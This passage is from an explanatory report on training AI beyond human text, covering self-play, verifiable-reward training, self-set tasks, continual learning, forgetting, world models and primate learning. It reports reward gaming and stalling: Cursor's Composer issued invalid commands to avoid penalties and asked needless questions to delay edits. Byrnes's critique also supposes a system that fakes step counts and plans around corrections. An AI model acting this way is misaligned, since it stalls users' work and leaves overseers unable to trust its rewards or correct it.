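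Developers who keep their human text and add rewrites to it therefore have little reason to fear collapse in a single round of training. Collapse over many rounds, which Kang and colleagues did not test, is harder to rule out because new web pages increasingly contain text by earlier models. For this reason, Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023. Older archives preserve the human text that Gerstgrasser and colleagues' remedy requires, but they don't include what people have published since.

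## Self-play and tasks with automatic checking

A model that rewrites web pages still depends on people to write the originals, but a chess program can generate training data by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. Wherever a program can check success, a system can make its own training data, and the limit becomes compute rather than the supply of human writing.

### How AlphaZero made its own data

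*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's parameters start out random.

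Before each move, the program runs a search of 800 simulations, each following one line of play a little further. The search favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates highly, or that have led to good positions. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own because the search looks ahead. The program plays both sides, choosing each move from π, and scores the finished game by the rules as a win (z = 1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).

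Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\mathsf T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second pushes the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third is weight decay on the parameters, θ. A better network improves the next search, which produces stronger games to learn from.

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, using a separate network for each. Training the chess network took nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. Most of the hardware generated training data, with 5,000 chips playing games and 64 newer ones training the network.

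The rules were almost the only outside input. They determined which moves the search could consider and the final result of each game. The designers also matched the network's layout to the board and limited the length of games. Like a model's rewrites of its own training text, the games added no information in the strict sense, but they turned computation into examples that a network could learn from.

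### Network size when games are unlimited

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Until play was nearly perfect, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker program. Each one-cell increase in board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

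Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated the effect of network size from that of compute. They used Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. With ample training, playing strength in Connect Four grew as N to the power 0.88. With the best network for each compute budget, it grew as compute to the power 0.55. Since both rules must hold for those best networks,

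$$N_{opt} \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about 4.2 times larger, compared with 3.2 times for a language model under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Extra parameters stopped helping only when play was close to perfect. Larger networks also played better after training on the same number of positions. If these results extrapolate to AlphaZero itself, its network may have been up to 100 times too small for its compute, but AlphaZero played harder games and used a different kind of network.

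Larger networks do not always play better, even when a program can generate unlimited training games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength in checkers and Oware rose with network size and then abruptly fell. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since different training settings produced stronger players. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so these late positions appear unusually often in the training games. The larger networks got better at them but worse at the early positions, which matter more. The mix of positions in the training games therefore limited the useful network size.

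Progress in reinforcement learning is harder to measure without an opponent, because a game's score may not rise smoothly with skill. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) therefore rated each trained network by the least compute needed to train a network of any size to the same score. Across several video games and a digit-recognition task, the best network size grew as compute to a power between 0.40 and 0.80. They thought more careful measurements might give a power of about 0.5 for every task.

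For a given amount of compute, the best networks for the video games were smaller than those for predicting text or images, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this is because rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. In the digit task, they varied how far ahead the learner had to consider rewards. Once this horizon was long enough, the number of attempts needed grew roughly in proportion to it, and a larger network only partly made up for this. They estimated that in the shooting game StarPilot, even an infinitely large network would need about half as many interactions as their largest one to reach the same score.

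Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tuned the training settings for each compute budget and then tested their predictions with ten times more compute. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. By these exponents, a tenfold increase in compute should be used to make the network about 2.7 times as large and train it on about 3.7 times as much experience. The predicted best size for the larger budget was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Following their rule, they raised the best published Craftax score from 20.6% to 54.0%, using 135 billion frames of play instead of four billion.

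In Craftax, a larger network was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Over this range, the players learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting enemies outside it. Replacing one skill with another took little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every task.

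These studies suggest that the best network size keeps growing with compute when a system can make its own data, but a developer may run out of compute before a larger network outperforms a smaller one. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a system trained on eight GPUs for 2.5 days reached a rating of 3,251 with a network of only 6.3 million parameters. A larger network grown from the smaller one caught up with it but did not overtake it in the time available. Much of the system's strength came from search, without which the small network's rating was 1,658.

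### Language models and checkable answers

A language model can also learn from its own attempts if a program can check them, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. This is called **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**. People supply problems and a way to check the answers, but no worked solutions.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training gives attempt i a weight of

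$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the list of rewards for that problem. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn.

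In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. Larger models generally improved more per problem and per unit of compute. The advantage of size levelled off above 32 billion parameters, and with little compute the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one. The same pattern held for Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

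This is good evidence that large models benefit from checkable tasks, but it does not isolate the effect of size. Larger models also start with more knowledge from pretraining, so more of their early attempts succeed and can be reinforced.

A model can usefully train on the same problem many more times than on the same text. With the total amount of training fixed, Tan and colleagues could use each problem 25 times without a significant loss of accuracy, although using each one 100 times caused overfitting. In ordinary pretraining, repetition begins to hurt performance after about four epochs. The difference may arise because the model writes new attempts each time a problem is repeated, whereas repeated text is always the same.

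*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes performance in such training as a curve that approaches a ceiling for a given model and set of problems. Choices such as the batch size and the exact training objective can move the ceiling, while others, such as the order of the problems, mostly change how fast the model approaches it. Like the loss floor in pretraining, the ceiling therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

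### Information per attempt

A pass-or-fail result says very little about a long answer. If the model has a probability p of success, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is one half. At a 1% chance of success it is 0.08 bits, and it is zero if the model always fails. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens, and the result does not show which of them were mistakes. Ordinary text, by contrast, supplies the right answer for every token. At a loss of 2, that comes to about 2.9 bits per token, though much of this is unpredictable detail that no model could learn to anticipate.

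If each of Beam's roughly 100 million attempts received only a pass or a fail, the results carried at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Beam has roughly 500 billion parameters, so these results could supply only a tiny part of the information the network might store.

Still, a little information from outside can lead to a great deal of learning. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games carried at most about 70 million bits, yet the program became better than any human player. At every position, its search gave the network improved probabilities for the possible moves, so the network learned from more than the final result. Most reinforcement learning on language models has no comparable search. Getting so little information from each attempt means that training takes a lot of compute, but it does not by itself limit what a model can eventually learn.

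### Models that set their own problems

People still have to write or collect the problems for this kind of training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed that requirement by having one model both set and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the other two. Running the program checks the answer. To encourage tasks that are hard but possible, the reward for setting a task is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or 0 if the model always or never solves it.

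Average scores on coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The method slightly outperformed earlier ones that used tens of thousands of human-written problems. The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because the models had already been pretrained on human text. Earlier training affected the results, since a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in code started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

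Many successors followed. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero sets mathematics questions that its solver is unsure about, Agent0 adds software tools, and SPICE draws its questions and answers from documents. R-Zero has no outside checker, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

Problems that a model sets for itself tend to stop being useful. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes rapid early gains followed by instability, as the problem-setter drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the problem-setter in R-Zero stagnates at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of variety do not detect this stagnation. *R-Diverse* (2026) gives as one reason that differently worded problems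 can keep testing the same reasoning skills.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that filtering the tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. Their model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the reward depended only on whether the model's answers agreed with one another. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward came from running the program. The training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no single right answer to learn.

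When the filter let through just 5% of the bad programs, the agreement reward became much higher than true accuracy in training, although the model's test scores still looked good. Even with the strict filter, learning eventually levelled off because the model ran out of new kinds of problem to set.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the problems useful for longer. Their system proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. For each theorem the system has not yet proved, one copy of the model writes a related, easier theorem, and another copy rates how relevant and natural it is. Without the ratings, over 80% of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", many of them long and convoluted. With the ratings, the system proved more theorems than ordinary reinforcement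 learning, and its estimated ceiling was 7% higher.

After 200 rounds, this seven-billion-parameter model had proved more of the roughly 3,300 target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four tries. The smaller model had eight tries at each theorem in every round, about 1,600 in all, and was training on those same theorems, so it isn't necessarily the better prover in general. But the result shows that a small network with enough checked practice can overtake one almost 100 times larger on a fixed set of problems.

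### Where checkable tasks come from

Lean can check a proof of any theorem the model invents. Most work has no such checker, so someone has to build an **environment**, meaning a setting for the model to act in and a program that scores the result. Bailey and colleagues point out that a fully general problem-setter would have to invent the environment and its scoring rule as well as the task. Some systems have begun to do this. *Learning What to Practice* mentions SPADE, which stores past environments as runnable programs and uses them to guide the creation of new ones.

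Training environments can cost more to run than to build. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, AlphaStar reached a high level at the video game StarCraft II by first imitating human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. That much practice is possible in a simulated game but not in a chemistry laboratory. The essay notes that AI companies have concentrated on tasks that are cheap to run and check.

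An expensive environment is also a reason to build a larger network. Hilton and colleagues express the total cost as proportional to

$$(N+N_e)\,E$$

where E is the number of interactions and N_e is the size of a network that would cost as much to run as the environment does. If N_e is large, making the network bigger adds little to the cost of each interaction and may reduce the number needed. They conclude that it is usually wasteful to train a network that is much cheaper to run than its environment.

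Checkers can also be wrong or incomplete. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a program that runs tests is harder to fool than a neural network trained to grade answers, because the network's grades are only approximate and training can exploit their errors. But a program cannot check answers to most open-ended requests, so developers still need learned graders for these.

It therefore matters whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics barely improved results in coding and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *Absolute Zero*, however, training two seven-billion-parameter models on programming tasks they set themselves raised their mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Practice in following a program step by step may carry over better than practice on mathematics problems. Both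 results concern subjects with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as giving good advice.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The main evidence for the second view, summarized in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), comes from comparing models before and after training when they have many attempts at each problem. The trained model does better with one attempt, but the original catches up if it has enough. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

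$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Training that raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 50% helps a lot if the model gets only one attempt. With 256 attempts, however, the original model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training can also make a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of many attempts.

There is also evidence that this training can produce new abilities. Bailey and colleagues' system proved more theorems than repeated attempts without training did. AlphaZero began with random parameters, so it had no useful chess knowledge to refine. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) cites Minimo, a system that learned to prove theorems from scratch. Studies may have found no new abilities in some language models partly because those models had received so little of this training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero,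 a well-known early example, used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

The distinction is partly a matter of degree. A random network gives every legal chess game some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually play a perfect one, but it would be odd to say that it could already play chess. A more useful test is whether the original model would find the answer in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning clearly can add abilities, but it works best where pretraining has already made success common enough for some attempts to be rewarded. For language models, self-made tasks reduce the need for human text in the later stages of training, but they don't yet replace the text that makes those stages possible.

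## Learning continuously from experience

Outside games, mathematics and code, often no program can check an answer, but the results of an action show whether it worked. Most language models cannot learn from these results, because developers freeze the parameters before release. **Continual learning** means updating a model from new experience after its main training, without losing earlier abilities. If a model kept learning from everything it did, its unique data, U, would grow for as long as it ran.

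Continual learning would remove the fixed limit on the amount of data, but new data would still arrive at a limited rate. A model that reads and writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, would process about 1.6 billion tokens a year. At that speed, it would take about 8,700 years to match the 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Reflection's Beam.

### The case for an era of experience

The best-known argument for learning this way is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that AI has used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. They add that this data can't include discoveries people have yet to make, so a system that only imitates people cannot go far beyond them. They think synthetic data doesn't solve the problem, because a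 model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for producing it. They conclude that data must come from the learner's own interactions, which change as the learner improves.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

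Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years instead of within one conversation, and to operate computers and laboratory equipment as well as produce text. Rewards would come from measured results instead of an expert's opinion of an answer. An expert who marks down a good but unfamiliar idea teaches the system to avoid it, but an experiment can show that the idea works.

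A text archive shows what other people did in situations they chose. A learner that acts can try whatever it is unsure about and see the results of its own mistakes, which may differ from the ones people make and write about. Experience also covers things nobody wrote down. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. An archive compiled before a configuration entered production could not have included its sensor readings. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as a separate model for each configuration.

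The argument is stronger on what experience can add than on whether human data has stopped being useful. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and a program could check every proof it generated. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulations with clear rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth. They expect newer methods to combine both strengths. But Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company.

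Rewards are the weakest part of the proposal. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and gradually correcting the network with the user's feedback. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a system could earn this reward by attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker. Developers can fix such problems as they notice them, but Byrnes argues that this stops working once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. He is mainly worried about safety, but a wrong reward also makes experience less useful as training data, because the system learns the wrong skill no matter how much experience it gets.

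### Pooling the experience of many copies

Some experience takes a long time to gather because it depends on slow events in the real world. Silver and Sutton note that new drugs still need lengthy trials, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Much of the rest is repetitive, since a model learns very little from the thousandth request to fix the same kind of bug.

A company can collect data faster by running many copies of a model and training on what they all encounter. At 50 tokens a second each, 10,000 copies would process about 16 trillion tokens a year, more than Beam's unique text. They would also encounter rare events much sooner. A single copy running continuously would encounter a once-in-10,000-hours event about every 14 months, while 10,000 copies would together encounter one about every hour. After the next update, every copy could benefit from what was learned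 from these events.

But 10,000 copies running for an hour do not learn what one learner would in 14 months. They all begin the hour with the same parameters, and until the next update none can build on what another has found. A child can use what it learned in the morning to attempt something harder in the afternoon. The copies can run thousands of year-long experiments at once, but each still takes a year. Their experience also overlaps, and some of it conflicts, because what is true of one user's project may be false of another's. Pooling the copies' experience therefore suits broad skills with quick feedback better than skills that depend on a long series of earlier lessons.

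### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data changes whichever parameters reduce the new error, even if older abilities depend on them. This loss of old abilities is called **catastrophic forgetting**. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it by training a network with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the network lost the ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one.

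The usual remedy is **replay**, which mixes old examples into the new training. Marek and colleagues had the model write these examples itself before each new task, and forgetting disappeared. For larger models, their most effective version penalized any change in the model's predictions on the old material:

$$L = L_{new} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_x p_{old}(x)\log\frac{p_{old}(x)}{p_{new}(x)}\right]$$

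Here p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities the model gives token x before and during the new training. The second term is zero if the predictions stay the same, and λ sets how strongly training protects them. The method almost eliminated forgetting when a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Marek and colleagues didn't have Llama's original training data, but when they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, it wrote text resembling that data.

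Replay works less well when the network is nearly full. Language models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, so a model with six million parameters holds at most about three megabytes. Marek and colleagues compared two models of that size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

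The useful size is based on how well a network does with the data it already has, but a network that will go on learning also needs room for later data. It may therefore be worth making such a network larger than its first training set would justify. Overtraining a small model saves money when people use it, but leaves less room for later learning.

Most evidence suggests that larger networks forget less. Among Marek and colleagues' models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones lost less of what they had learned, although replay made a bigger difference than size. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with the earlier versions they were trained from. They counted the questions that the earlier version answered correctly and the later one got wrong, then subtracted the number expected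 from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and generally lower in larger models. Some of this measured forgetting may not have been lost knowledge. For example, a model trained further on code might answer a question about a president and then carry on writing code, which made its answer hard to extract.

Robots show a similar pattern. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that control models with 17 million parameters in their main network got worse at earlier tasks after learning new ones, while models with 250 million got slightly better at them. All of these models started from random parameters, so pretraining did not cause the difference.

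Larger networks do not always forget less. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that models of every size tested lost 30 to 40 points of earlier ability after ordinary further training on science questions. When the training method restricted how the parameters could change, larger models kept more. A likely explanation is that extra parameters provide room to store new skills separately, but ordinary training does not push the network to use that room.

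### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call **loss of plasticity**. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training image classifiers on thousands of similar tasks, one after another. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures of a new pair of things, such as cats and houses, and then had to sort 200 new pictures. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear classifier, which has no intermediate layers.

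In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated walking robot improved for about three million steps, but then its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

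Many of the units inside these networks had stopped responding or had become too similar to one another. Dohare and colleagues' solution, **continual backpropagation**, keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where h_i is the unit's output and the w_ik are the parameters on its connections to the next layer. Now and then, the method replaces a unit that has a very low score with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. In the 100-object experiment, replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 steps was enough to prevent the loss of plasticity. Penalizing large parameters, as weight decay does, also helped in many cases, while dropout made things worse.

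Larger networks lose plasticity more slowly. Dohare and colleagues tested networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on a sequence of tasks with scrambled images of digits. The smallest network lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured the effect of size in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Each model trained on five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese and six other languages, and then began the cycle again with fresh text. At intervals, the researchers tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. For all but the smallest models, training on the other languages helped at first but eventually began to hurt. The number of five-billion-token tasks before the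 decline began was about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,N^{0.83}$$

A model ten times larger can therefore train on almost seven times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts that the decline would start after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about nine trillion for one with seven billion. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would already be past that point. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it only after about 540 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of the effective stock of text.

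The last figure extrapolates the formula to a model 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, so it is very uncertain. The measured effect was also fairly small. Mixing all the languages together did not prevent the effect, so sudden changes of subject cannot be the only cause. The models used a weight decay of 0.1, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite other work in which stronger weight decay preserved plasticity better. So the strong regularization that lets an oversized network benefit from a small dataset may also help it keep learning afterwards.

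### Parameters, context and external memory

A model can use new information without changing its parameters. Its developer or user can put a document into its context, which is the text it processes before answering, or store the document in an external memory for the model to search. A strong model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context. Information added this way takes effect immediately, is easy to remove, affects only one user, and doesn't make the model forget what it has already learned.

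However, the context has limited space, and processing a long context takes extra computation. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. A note that a customer likes short emails works well, but notes on an unusual programming system are a poor substitute for practice with it. Information stored outside the parameters also takes up no room in the network, so only learning that changes the parameters gives a developer a reason to make the network larger.

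Older methods for protecting those parameters do not always suit large models. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, stores a measure of each parameter's importance to earlier tasks and discourages changes to the important ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as too resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. In *SCALE* (2025), Lee, Choi and colleagues instead froze a model's existing parameters, added new ones, and trained some of the new ones on Korean text. The model forgot less English than it did with the usual methods, and its results in Korean were competitive. A network that learns this way grows along with its experience, so its developer doesn't have to choose its final size in advance.

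Deployed systems already learn from their users. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model, Composer, on people's interactions with it because, the company says, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described the method in March 2026 and can release a new version as often as every five hours. A summary on daily.dev reports that Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use. After this training, the model's code edits stayed in place 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

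Composer also learned to exploit its reward, a mild version of the problem Byrnes describes. It issued invalid commands to avoid negative scores and asked unnecessary questions to delay edits.

Cursor applied a similar method to Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion almost at once, so these gains, though useful, are little evidence that a model can learn from results that take months to appear.

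### Learning a model of the world

When real experience is scarce, a learner can get more from it by learning to predict what will happen next. A **world model** takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts the result, so the learner can test actions without performing them. AlphaZero could look ahead because it was given the rules of chess, but a world model has to learn the rules from experience.

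EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to Atari video games. It learns a compressed description of the screen and trains a network to predict how that description and the reward will change after each action. Before acting, it samples several actions, uses the network to predict their results, and concentrates its remaining simulations on the most promising ones. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest network, which produces better training targets than the original ones.

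The standard test allows 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. Researchers rate the results on a scale on which random play scores 0 and a human baseline scores 1:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29, so it beat the human baseline in more than half of the games. It still struggled in games where rewards are rare and come only after long sequences of actions. A person who sees a key and a locked door has a good idea of what to try, while the program has to find a reward by chance before rewards can guide its search. Two hours of play therefore don't give them equal amounts of experience, since the person brings knowledge from outside the game.

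Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to play Minecraft from recordings, without playing the game itself. Its world model, a large network that predicts video, trained on 2,500 hours of people playing, together with their mouse and keyboard actions. The program then practised inside the predicted video, with rewards based on events labelled in the recordings. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, which can take thousands of actions, after learning only from recordings. It also did much better than earlier systems that imitated people and had used 100 times as much data. In a separate test, a world model with actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours still learned most of what a model with all the actions did about their effects. This suggests that ordinary video could teach a model much of how the world behaves, with a little labelled experience to show what its own actions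 do.

Dreamer 4's milestone was obtaining diamonds at all, which is far from playing reliably. It also relied on people to explore the game first, so a fixed collection of recordings limited it much as a fixed collection of text limits a language model. If the predicted video is wrong, the program may learn a trick that fails in the real game, and only real play would reveal the mistake. An earlier version, DreamerV3 (2023), played the real game and obtained diamonds without any human examples.

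World models reduce the data a learner needs from the world by spending more compute on each observation. Suppose that a program learns from k imagined steps for every real one, and that each step takes about c operations. With U real steps, its compute is roughly

$$C \approx c\,(1+k)\,U$$

plus the cost of training the world model. Raising k from 10 to 100 multiplies this part of the compute by about nine without requiring any new experience. Like a model's rewrites of its own training text, the imagined steps add no new information about the world, so the benefit must eventually run out.

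Replacing real steps with predictions from a learned world model makes most sense when real steps are slow or expensive. Running a program usually takes less compute than predicting its result and is more accurate, which helps explain why language-model training makes little use of learned world models. Nobody has yet shown a world model that covers the full range of work language models do.

World models also affect how large a network is worth building, because they give the network more to learn from each observation. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, while predicting the next frame of a video tests the network on thousands of details. Even if many of those details are useless, a learner with little experience and very few rewards could make use of a much larger network if it also learned to predict what it sees.

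## Whether large-brained primates need long childhoods to learn

The comparison between training data and childhood starts from the observation that primate species with large brains for their body size also tend to mature late for their size. Female white-faced capuchin monkeys, which weigh about 2.5 kilograms, first give birth at six or seven years old, according to *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus capucinus)* (Eadie, 2015). *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2016) gives an age of 13 to 14 for orangutans on Borneo and 15 to 16 for those on Sumatra. Women among the !Kung, who until recently lived by foraging in the Kalahari Desert, had their first child at 19 on average, according to *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage*.

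Some of this difference comes from body size, since larger animals generally take longer to grow. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) cites a comparison of primate species that accounts for body size. In species whose relative brain size is one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread among species) above average, females start to reproduce 0.6 standard deviations later. They also have fewer births per year and live only slightly longer.

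Human childhood is unusual mainly in the years after weaning. Chimpanzees nurse for about four years and Bornean orangutans for more than five (Chiappa, Singh and Pellicer, 2018, *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task*). Human mothers wean earlier than other great apes, but their children then depend on other people for food for many more years.

### What the need-to-learn hypothesis predicts

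Ross and Jones proposed in 1999 that a complicated, unpredictable way of life favours both a larger brain and a longer juvenile period, because the young need both the ability and the time to learn. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan (not the Kaplan of the scaling-law paper) and colleagues developed a similar idea for humans in 2000. Their theory treats the brain and learned skills as investments. Children eat more than they produce for many years, and make up for this as adults by obtaining rich foods that are hard to get, such as game. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (2020) explains that the theory also links long childhoods to long lives, help from older relatives, and men's contributions to feeding women and children.

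If learning determines when an animal can start to reproduce, at least one skill that adults need should reach the adult level only shortly before reproduction begins. Difficult skills should also mature later than easy ones, and populations with more difficult diets should mature later than others.

Birds fit the first prediction, according to Schuppli and colleagues, but most mammals become competent foragers long before they reproduce. A young mammal usually has to feed itself as soon as it stops nursing, so it has to learn how by then. The time needed for learning might therefore determine the age of weaning in most mammals, but not the age at first birth.

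### Tests on monkeys and apes

Eadie tested the hypothesis on 49 wild capuchins in Costa Rica. She ranked fruits by how much skill and strength it took to find, pick and open them, and then timed the monkeys as they fed. Her measure was the number of bites a monkey swallowed for each second it spent on these tasks:

| Age | Difficult fruits, bites per 100 seconds | Easy fruits, bites per 100 seconds |
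|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 years | 2.6 | 18 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2.7 | 15 |
| 5 to 7 years | 2.0 | 21 |
| 7 years and over | 6.7 | 15 |

Young monkeys did as well as adults on easy fruits but less than half as well on difficult ones. Strength does not seem to be the main reason. Adult males weigh about 45% more than adult females, yet they did equally well on difficult fruits. Females aged five to seven are nearly full-grown but did only a third as well as adult females, although this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

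These results fit the hypothesis, but the monkeys showed no improvement on difficult fruits between the ages of one and seven, which is odd if they were learning all that time. Eadie suggests that they may need to reach some threshold of skill before their performance improves, or that older juveniles attempt these fruits in worse conditions. She also could not determine which monkeys were dominant, and dominant monkeys may get the better fruit. Because the oldest group includes every monkey over seven, the study cannot show whether skill matures at about the age of first birth or years later.

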